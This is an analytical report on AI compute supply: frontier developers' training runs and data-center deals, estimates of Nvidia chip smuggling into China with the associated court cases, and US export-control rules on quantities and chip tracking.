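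Those chips also have to be in one place. OpenAI's site at Abilene held about 255,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so the run would have taken nearly 115 days there even if the site had been used for nothing else. Chips of one type are preferable, since fast ones otherwise sit idle until slow ones finish. A developer that wants to make such a run in 2028 therefore has to reserve a site, a power supply and a large block of identical chips about two years earlier, because it can't rely on buying whatever chips are for sale in 2028.

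Anthropic's contracts show how far ahead developers commit to buying compute. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives a total equal to about 13 years of the company's compute spending at its third-quarter 2026 rate. One of the deals Channel Insider lists, with Riot Platforms, runs for 20 years. Only part of this capacity can be for training, but the cluster for the next large training run has to come from capacity reserved the same way.

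Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted about 100,000 GB200s and GB300s running worldwide on July 1, 2026, with another 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million announced. The count of running chips is much too low. The index lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as 110,000 chips still being installed, while SpaceX's filing describes about 440,000 there. The announced total is a better guide to buyers' plans, though some of those projects may never happen.

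After a final training run, the cluster goes back to experiments and inference, so a developer can justify building it even if large runs are rare. The largest planned run affects the size and network speed a single cluster needs, while experiments and inference mostly determine how many chips the company needs in total.

Training could regain some of its importance. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that developers can now make their runs much larger because the supply of chips kept growing in the meantime. A tenfold increase, to 10^28 FLOP, would use 46 percent of what OpenAI's end-2025 fleet can compute in a year, and final runs would then be a major source of demand.

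### The frontier developers in the wider market

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share was 10 to 15 percent. The result depends on how long buyers take to install their chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by then. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers' 6.1 million made up 38 percent. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the five developers' share was 51 percent.

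Much of the remaining compute belongs to companies with other uses for it. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Smaller developers train their own language models, and many firms run models whose weights anyone can download. Others use the chips for image and sound generation, biology or robotics. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much compute each of these uses takes.

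If all five frontier developers spent 7 percent of their compute on their frontier models' final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs took roughly 3 percent of the world's compute. The true share could easily be half or twice that, because no other frontier developer has published a comparable figure.

The leading developers account for a larger share of the growth in AI compute than of the existing stock. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years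 and reach about 80 percent within five.

Most of this spending responds to customer demand. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* explains that a coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the errors and tries again, so one request can take far more inference than a single chatbot answer.

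Better software and chips have not reduced total demand for computing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Yet demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it gets cheaper that total spending on it rises.

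### From a gigawatt site to Nvidia's revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their money reaches Nvidia through cloud companies, which pay for the site and chips up front and recover the cost through years of rent. A gigawatt of IT power can run about 478,000 GB200s, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. At the typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, each chip and its share of the servers, network, building and power supply cost about $63,000. The chips alone cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At an illustrative $35,000 each, they would account for $17 billion, more than half the cost of the site.

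Tom's Guide cites a Reuters report that Anthropic will pay $45 billion over six years to rent about 460 megawatts from the cloud company Nscale, probably with Nvidia's Rubin chips. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion Lambda Cloud Deal* describes a reported $35 billion contract for 350 megawatts. Both contracts come to about $100 million per megawatt, more than three times the typical construction cost. The rent also has to cover electricity, staff, interest and profit, and a site with Rubin chips may cost more to build than a typical one.

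Nvidia sometimes helps finance this demand. The *Wall Street Journal*, as cited by Pulse 2.0, reported that Nvidia would hold the lease on the data center in the Lambda deal. Nvidia would be selling chips for a building whose rent it had promised to pay, and would lose money on the lease if the project failed.

In its annual report for the fiscal year ending in January 2026, Nvidia attributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue to one "AI research and deployment company" that bought cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks the company is OpenAI but can't tell whether the amount exceeded 10 percent of revenue, a common threshold for such disclosures.

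A rough estimate suggests that it did. OpenAI added about 1.36 million H100e in 2025. If Nvidia's cumulative sales tripled that year, as the world's stock of AI compute did, Nvidia sold nearly 9 million H100e. OpenAI's additions would be about 16 percent of that.

Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023 and have since grown about 70 percent a year, roughly as fast as investment by the biggest cloud companies. Axios put that investment at nearly $700 billion for 2026. That figure includes leases, power contracts and maintenance, so it overstates spending on new chips.

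### Which shortages bind

To make an accelerator, a packaging plant mounts a processor beside stacks of fast memory and joins them with thousands of fine connections. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity delays the finished chip. The chip then needs a building with power and cooling.

A shortage of chips and a shortage of buildings to house them both raise the price of renting a chip, so the 30 percent rise in rental prices shows that chips in operation are scarce but not why. Chip production clearly limits the world total. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year, too slowly for every large developer to expand as fast as Anthropic. Its November overview describes demand for chips as still ahead of supply.

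Buildings and power limit how quickly a developer can use the chips it has ordered. Air Street Press argues that the main constraints have moved to power, land, cooling, permits and finance. OpenAI had contracts for 26 gigawatts by July 2026, nearly 14 times the capacity it had at the end of 2025. Those contracts included 10 gigawatts of a custom Broadcom chip that had not yet shipped in volume, so waiting for chips also contributed to the delay.

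The two shortages can ease at different times. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install delivered hardware in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. That speed depends on having a finished building with power. A buyer without one may have to wait two years, even if its chips are ready.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic looked for small sites

In September 2026, CNBC reported that Anthropic was seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts in Britain and the Nordic countries, that OpenAI was seeking similar sites in the Nordics, and that both had held talks in the United States. OpenAI replied that it was building a varied portfolio because different kinds of work need different infrastructure. 李's *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心* describes the CNBC report in detail.

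The main attraction of small sites was speed. Jabez Tan of Structure Research, a firm that studies data centers, told CNBC that getting a few megawatts at a site that already has power is often more practical than waiting for a large block in one place. Local opposition has slowed big projects in the United States, and land and power are scarce in much of Europe. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) also describes the small sites as a way to add capacity while gigawatt projects are under construction.

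Small sites suit inference because each can answer its own users' requests. According to figures from the property company JLL, cited by 李, inference made up 9 percent of the world's data-center workload in 2025 and training 14 percent. JLL expects inference to overtake training by 2027 and to reach 37 percent in 2030, compared with 13 percent for training. Training could still grow in absolute terms because the total workload is growing. Suppliers are preparing for this shift. Nvidia announced in February that it would work with data-center companies on small sites for inference, and Crusoe, which built OpenAI's campus in Texas, is also investing in smaller facilities.

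If the reported megawatts refer to IT power, a site of this size would hold about 9,600 to 14,400 GB200s, or 24,000 to 36,000 H100e. A 25-megawatt site would add less than 2 percent to OpenAI's end-2025 fleet, yet two of the companies with the most computing power in the world considered that much capacity worth negotiating for.

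## How many chips are diverted

Smugglers have moved far more chips than one 25-megawatt site would hold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of what was physically in China. It is slightly more than SpaceXAI's whole fleet at the time, but many buyers hold the smuggled chips.

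Epoch AI made the estimate with a simulation that draws a random value for each uncertain input, adds up the result, and repeats this many times to see how widely the totals vary. It ran the simulation in two ways, one starting from known cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other from the market for restricted chips inside China. A smuggled chip normally leaves the legal supply chain and then enters that market, so the two totals should roughly agree.

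### Counting from known cases

Epoch AI lists 12 alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that are known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Some of the allegations may be false, some of the chips may never have reached China, and other smuggling has escaped notice. The calculation is therefore:

total smuggled = alleged H100e × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

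The two largest cases involve the server maker Supermicro and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then subtracts about 20 percent more for inaccurate reporting. Using the middle of each range leaves about 153,000 H100e of detected smuggling. The estimate of total smuggling then depends on the assumed detection rate.

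| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The full simulation of this route has a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate accounts for most of the spread. Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI bases its central value of 25 percent on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect 33 percent. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The top of its range for the detection rate is 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a footnote, a discrepancy that mostly affects the low end of the estimate.

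### Counting from the resale market

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them and talk to journalists. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI estimates the number of diverted chips by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells.

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, which gives 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks around 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which raises the total to 144,000. The simulation gives a higher figure because it allows a few dealers to sell far more than the mean. Sales per dealer are the most uncertain input, since the top of the range is nearly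 60 times the bottom.

For 2025, Epoch AI widened its assumed range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200, and raised the maximum it assumed for sales from April to July, when the United States had blocked the H20. The *Financial Times* reported over $1 billion of smuggled chips in those months, nearly $400 million of it from one seller. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

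The resale route gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages the simulated totals from the two routes, with more weight on the known cases. Because both distributions have a long upper tail, averaging raises the median, so the combined median of 660,000 is close to the higher of the two routes' medians. Averaging also narrows the range, to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The narrower range is justified only if the two routes have different sources of error, but they rely on some of the same press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

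### Earlier estimates

In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers were moving hundreds to low thousands of chips that year, and it expected larger operations to follow. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggling probably grew, since the October 2023 rules ended legal sales of the A800 and H800. But journalists also looked much harder in 2024, so some of the increase in the estimates may be smuggling that earlier observers missed.

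CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable, and two dealers could easily have listed the same servers. Its central estimate is that smuggled chips provided 10 percent of the training capacity and 6 percent of the inference capacity that China acquired in 2024.

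ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's conversion of each estimate into H100e.

| Estimate | Chips | H100e | 90 percent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

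Epoch AI's chip counts are 24 percent higher than the others for 2024 and 30 percent higher for 2025, but its H100e figures are 54 percent higher in both years. The rest of the gap comes from different assumptions about which chips smugglers chose. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83 percent were H100s or similar, while CNAS assumes 67 percent, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300.

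The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method of counting dealers. The estimates also change as new cases become public. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to the Supermicro charges. A new case doesn't necessarily raise the total, because an estimate that allows for undetected smuggling may already include those chips.

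Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on dealers or informants. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of the gap may come from ordinary servers or differences in how customs offices record goods, and some probably overlaps with the known cases. Still, the gap suggests a total in the hundreds of thousands of H100e is realistic.

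### From six chips to a hundred thousand

The largest known case is more than ten thousand times the size of the smallest. The table shows most of the cases on Epoch AI's list and the kind of evidence for each.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| College student | 6 | 2 | Press reports |
| Shenzhen merchant | 60 | 19 | Press reports |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
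| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 | Press reports |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 | Press reports |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 | Press reports |
| Li Ming and Aperia | 15,600 | 15,600 | Allegations, probably the Singapore fraud case |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Press reports, later US charges without a chip count |
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | US charges, one guilty plea |

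Half of the 12 cases involve no more than about 2,000 H100e each. But the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 percent of the alleged computing power, so most of what investigators and journalists have found did not leave the legal supply chain in small lots. Small cases may well be harder to detect. If so, their true share is larger.

Many small sales are compatible with large-scale smuggling, because chips can also move in bulk and then be sold in small quantities. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and many sellers in the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation had only dozens. Some of their stock may have come from a diversion of tens of thousands of chips. Supermicro servers were popular with the dealers that the *Financial Times* investigated, though Epoch AI can't tell how many of those servers came from the scheme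 prosecutors describe.

The low end of the range comes from C4ADS, a research group that works from public records (C4ADS 2026). It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025, worth $13.4 million. At the universities' price of about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would have held roughly 440 chips, or about nine each. The findings cover only chips named in accessible documents, and C4ADS considers them almost certainly an undercount.

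### What the courts have established

Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips in the Hao Global case as having reached China because a plea deal supports that number. This is the best-supported figure, though one of the smaller ones. Most of the others are allegations by prosecutors or journalists.

Singaporean authorities charged three people with fraud in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million, the same as Epoch AI's combined value for Li Ming and Aperia. The servers went to Malaysia. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports the Singaporean minister Shanmugam as saying that nobody yet knew for certain whether they had gone on from there. Fraud convictions might not establish where the chips ended up.

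The Supermicro case is the largest. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at their direction in 2024 and 2025. It gives an amount diverted only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it alleges that at least $510 million of servers went to China. At the scheme's average price and mix of chips, that would be about 29,000 H100e. The indictment also alleges that most of the Southeast Asian company's orders ended up in China, so Epoch AI assumes that at least half did.

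Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't prove the $2.5 billion figure, because a conspiracy charge doesn't depend on the number of chips. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court has moved his trial from November to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang remains a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant, and prosecutors allege that the three men deceived its compliance staff.

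In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, for allegedly helping to forge documents to hide server exports to China (report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026)).

Some charges concern chips that may never have been shipped. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* accuses three people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company to ship to China through Thailand. Such an attempt is evidence of demand, but the chips count as diverted only if they arrived.

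### Megaspeed

The first evidence against Megaspeed was that it had imported more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, and that Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks there equivalent to about 86,000. The difference is the 50,000 chips on Epoch AI's list. The missing chips could also be in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, so Epoch AI treated zero diversion as possible.

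That now looks much less likely. On December 8, 2026, US prosecutors added a fourth defendant to the Supermicro case, Sam Shao, who heads a Chinese electronics company. They allege that he paid for Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). Shao is believed to be in China, and Megaspeed has called its business "legitimate and lawful" (Gulf News, *Nvidia chip diversion*, 2026).

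Other evidence is suggestive but gives no reliable count:

- Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary earlier in 2026 and found unused server racks but no GPUs. An unnamed official told Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, that investigators believe much of the company's hardware went on to China.
- Two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).
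- The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 23. The notice cites a "significant risk" that the listed companies were or would become involved in diversion, which is a weaker claim than a finding that they had diverted chips (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026)).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that the company had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips. But he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to a congressional summary cited by Gioino (2026) in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

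*Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 in Megaspeed's internal records, which Reuters reviewed. The largest hardware orders include about 6,500 servers with H100s or H200s, which is 52,000 H100e at eight chips per server. Another order is for 249 GB300 modules at $3.2 million each, which would add 45,000 H100e if each module is a full rack of 72 chips. Reuters could not establish which orders the suppliers fulfilled.

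A fulfilled order also doesn't imply smuggling. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary appears in the records as a major customer for computing services. One of its agreements covers 2,248 modules, exactly the number of servers in one of Megaspeed's H200 orders. Alibaba may have rented those servers outside China, which US rules generally permit.

The December charges also raise the possibility that some of Megaspeed's missing chips were in Supermicro servers that Shao paid for, in which case the list may count them twice. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the company that bought the Supermicro servers as separate, partly because press reports named Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres, as Megaspeed's suppliers. A complete overlap would reduce the alleged total from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e, but this is unlikely because the records that Reuters reviewed show large orders from Aivres.

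### Smuggling beside China's other sources

The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates for each source of China's computing power up to about the end of 2025, with Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling in the last row.

| Source | H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
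| Smuggled (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Smuggled (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1,600,000 |

Based on ChinaTalk's estimate, smuggled chips provide 16 percent of the computing power that Chinese companies can use and 25 percent of the computing power inside China. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, the shares are 22 and 33 percent. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would provide more than half of the computing power inside China.

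Huawei makes nearly four-fifths of the domestic total, mostly with its Ascend 910C. Almost half of the legal imports are H20s, about 1.5 million chips that provide only 224,000 H100e. Most of the rest are A800s and H800s from before October 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the average smuggled chip provides about 1.4 H100e, compared with 0.15 for an H20. Smugglers therefore brought in about a quarter as many chips as legal importers did, but more computing power.

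ChinaTalk's other estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese models need, is of little use for measuring smuggling. ChinaTalk assumed that about 20 percent of China's installed computing power is in use at a given moment. Changing that share by one percentage point changes the estimated total by roughly 186,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggled chips.

### Licensed H200s and the outlook for 2026

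Licensed H200s could change these proportions quickly. Each counts as one H100e, so 460,000 of them would double China's legal imports. In one forecast, China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 (with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000), or roughly 800,000 H100e. H200s would provide about 60 percent of that total, or nearly half a million chips, and Huawei about 25 percent. The remaining 15 percent would come from smuggling and from Ascend chips that foreign factories made illegally for Huawei.

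The H200 part is the most doubtful. ChinaTalk left the H200 orders out of its estimate because they were then unconfirmed and in what it called regulatory limbo. American approval also does not guarantee delivery. After the United States lifted its block on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. Gioino reports that in December 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticized the administration for failing to vet and reject H200 license applications. His criticism shows that the licenses are still in dispute, but not how many chips have been delivered.

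If no H200s arrived, the rest of the forecast supply would total about 325,000 H100e. Smuggled and illegally made chips would then make up 38 percent of the new supply instead of 15 percent, even though the number of these chips would be the same.

Later estimates better fit the forecast for Huawei, which implies output equal to about 80,000 B300s. IFP, as cited by David Feith of the Hudson Institute, expects between 62,000 and 160,000, or 1 to 2 percent of American production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and identifies a shortage of fast memory as the main constraint. Chinese chips are therefore unlikely to replace a large supply of licensed or smuggled foreign chips this year.

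The forecast allows for at most about 120,000 smuggled H100e in 2026, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. A fall is plausible, since investigators have broken up several large operations, and licensed H200s would reduce the demand for smuggled ones. But the news from late 2026 provides little evidence for or against the forecast, because the criminal charges and Megaspeed's records mainly concern shipments from 2024 and 2025. Huang told the Senate on December 3 that he believed smugglers were still moving computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The volume for 2026 may stay unclear for some time, since prosecutors didn't reveal shipments from the spring of 2025 until March 2026.

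## Where rules draw the line on quantity

US export rules set no minimum quantity for China, so even one unlicensed H100 there counts as diverted. For most other countries, a short-lived US rule issued in January 2025 would have let each buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has since drafted an international agreement with a limit of 16 H100s.

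The two limits differ by a factor of about 100 because the American rule was meant to keep other countries about a generation behind the leading developers, while MIRI's agreement is meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in 2025. Known as the AI Diffusion Rule, it required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions.

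Companies from 18 close allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could generally buy as many chips as they wanted for use in allied countries. The US would generally refuse sales to China and other countries under its arms embargoes. Limits on quantity applied everywhere else, including India, Singapore and Poland.

BIS measured quantities in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The table uses that figure to convert the rule's main limits into H100s. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* gives nearly the same numbers.

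| Limit | TPP | H100s | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments the exporter must report | over 3.2 million | about 200 | Sales under the small-order exemption |
| Small-order exemption | 26.9 million | 1,699 | Each owner, per calendar year |
| Country cap | 790 million | 49,900 | Each country, total for 2025–2027 |
| Approved operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | Each company in each country |
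| Approved operator, late 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | Each company in each country |
| Approved operator, late 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | Each company in each country |
| Approved operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | Each company in each country |

To use the small-order exemption, a company had to buy directly from the exporter, not through a distributor, and certify that it was still under the limit for the year. The allowance renewed every January, so one company could have accumulated about 5,100 H100s by the end of 2027. These purchases did not count toward the country cap, and the exemption did not limit the number of buyers. Thirty companies in one country could therefore have imported 51,000 H100s in a single year, more than the country's cap for three years. The ban on distributors would have made it harder to use shell companies this way.

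Larger orders needed a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve them until the country reached its cap, and then refuse. A country could double its cap if its government gave the United States security assurances. A data-center operator that passed a security review got its own allowance, which did not count against the cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

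American and allied companies could get a single authorization to build almost anywhere. They could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

### How BIS chose the numbers

BIS concluded that military and intelligence services in "countries of concern", including China, could use even small quantities of advanced chips, for instance to design weapons. For other countries, it worried about clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, and about chips being sent on to China.

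BIS described the small-order exemption as covering quantities "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". The exempt amount, 1,699 H100s, can complete a training run of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization. That is small compared with frontier training runs, and a seventeenth of 10^26 FLOP, the level above which the same rule restricted exports of a model's weights. But it is also 1.8 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a very good model released a few weeks before the rule.

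The country cap fits the stated aim less well. CSIS describes the objective as keeping these countries at least a generation behind the frontier, with 10^26 FLOP as the dividing line. A country that put its whole allocation of 49,900 H100s into one cluster could complete a training run of that size in under 60 days. Such a cluster would have been unlikely, though, because many buyers would have shared the cap.

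BIS estimated how large a cluster developers would need for the most advanced models, and set the allowances for approved operators about 12 months behind that forecast. Shifting the allowances a year earlier gives an implied forecast of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, 270,000 in late 2025 and 320,000 in 2026.

The first number matches Colossus 1, the largest site at the time. The others are far below the record sites of late 2025 and 2026, but well above what the largest known training run needed. That run, for Grok 4, used an estimated equivalent of 146,000 H100s for 100 days. An operator with its full allowance for late 2026 could have completed a run nearly twice that size. The rule would have kept foreign operators from matching the largest sites, but perhaps not the largest training runs.

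CSIS objected that the caps would become more restrictive as chips improved. It calculated that the small-order exemption, equal to 1,700 H100s, would cover only about 450 GB300s. Most of that decline is harmless to the buyer because each GB300 does more work, but some of it is a real loss. CSIS's figures count a GB300 as 3.8 H100s, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high, because TPP uses the number format in which a chip scores highest and the GB300 is especially fast with 4-bit numbers. Under the exemption, a buyer who needed 8-bit arithmetic would have received about a third less computing power from GB300s than from H100s.

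The more serious objection concerned countries planning large data-center expansions. CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most. Malaysia's data-center capacity was set to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of that designed for Nvidia's latest chips. That portion could hold roughly 2 million H100e, assuming the power consumption of a GB200, or about 40 times the country cap. CSIS warned that such countries might build their own AI industries outside American control or rely more on open models, which the rule left unrestricted.

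The caps never took effect. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Federal Register's entry for the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) lists the rescission as planned.

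### Limits on each chip in 2026

American policy in 2026 has mostly returned to limits on the performance of each chip. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming that it would deny licenses for certain chips bound for China and began reviewing applications case by case. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided the applicant meets further conditions. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the B200's TPP of about 36,000 is too high.

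A limit on each chip's performance does not restrict how much total computing power a buyer can assemble from weaker chips. Chinese companies legally assembled computing power from about 1.5 million H20s.

Congress is close to adding more controls through the annual defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. It includes three measures, as The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports:

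- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to check whether their chips have been diverted.
- The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*) that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. That would affect the chips Chinese companies rent abroad, which are their largest source of computing power.

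In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move to add the three measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the sponsors needed on December 3, and that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so passage looks likely. As of December 9, the House had not yet voted on the final text, but it could do so within days.

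### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act is the measure most relevant to small lots because its requirement applies to every covered chip product exported, whatever the size of the order. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether a product has been diverted. Exporters would also have to tell BIS when a check fails to rule out diversion or shows signs of tampering.

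The department could choose among several mechanisms. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists data center inspections, statements from the company that owns the chips, and signals from the chips themselves.

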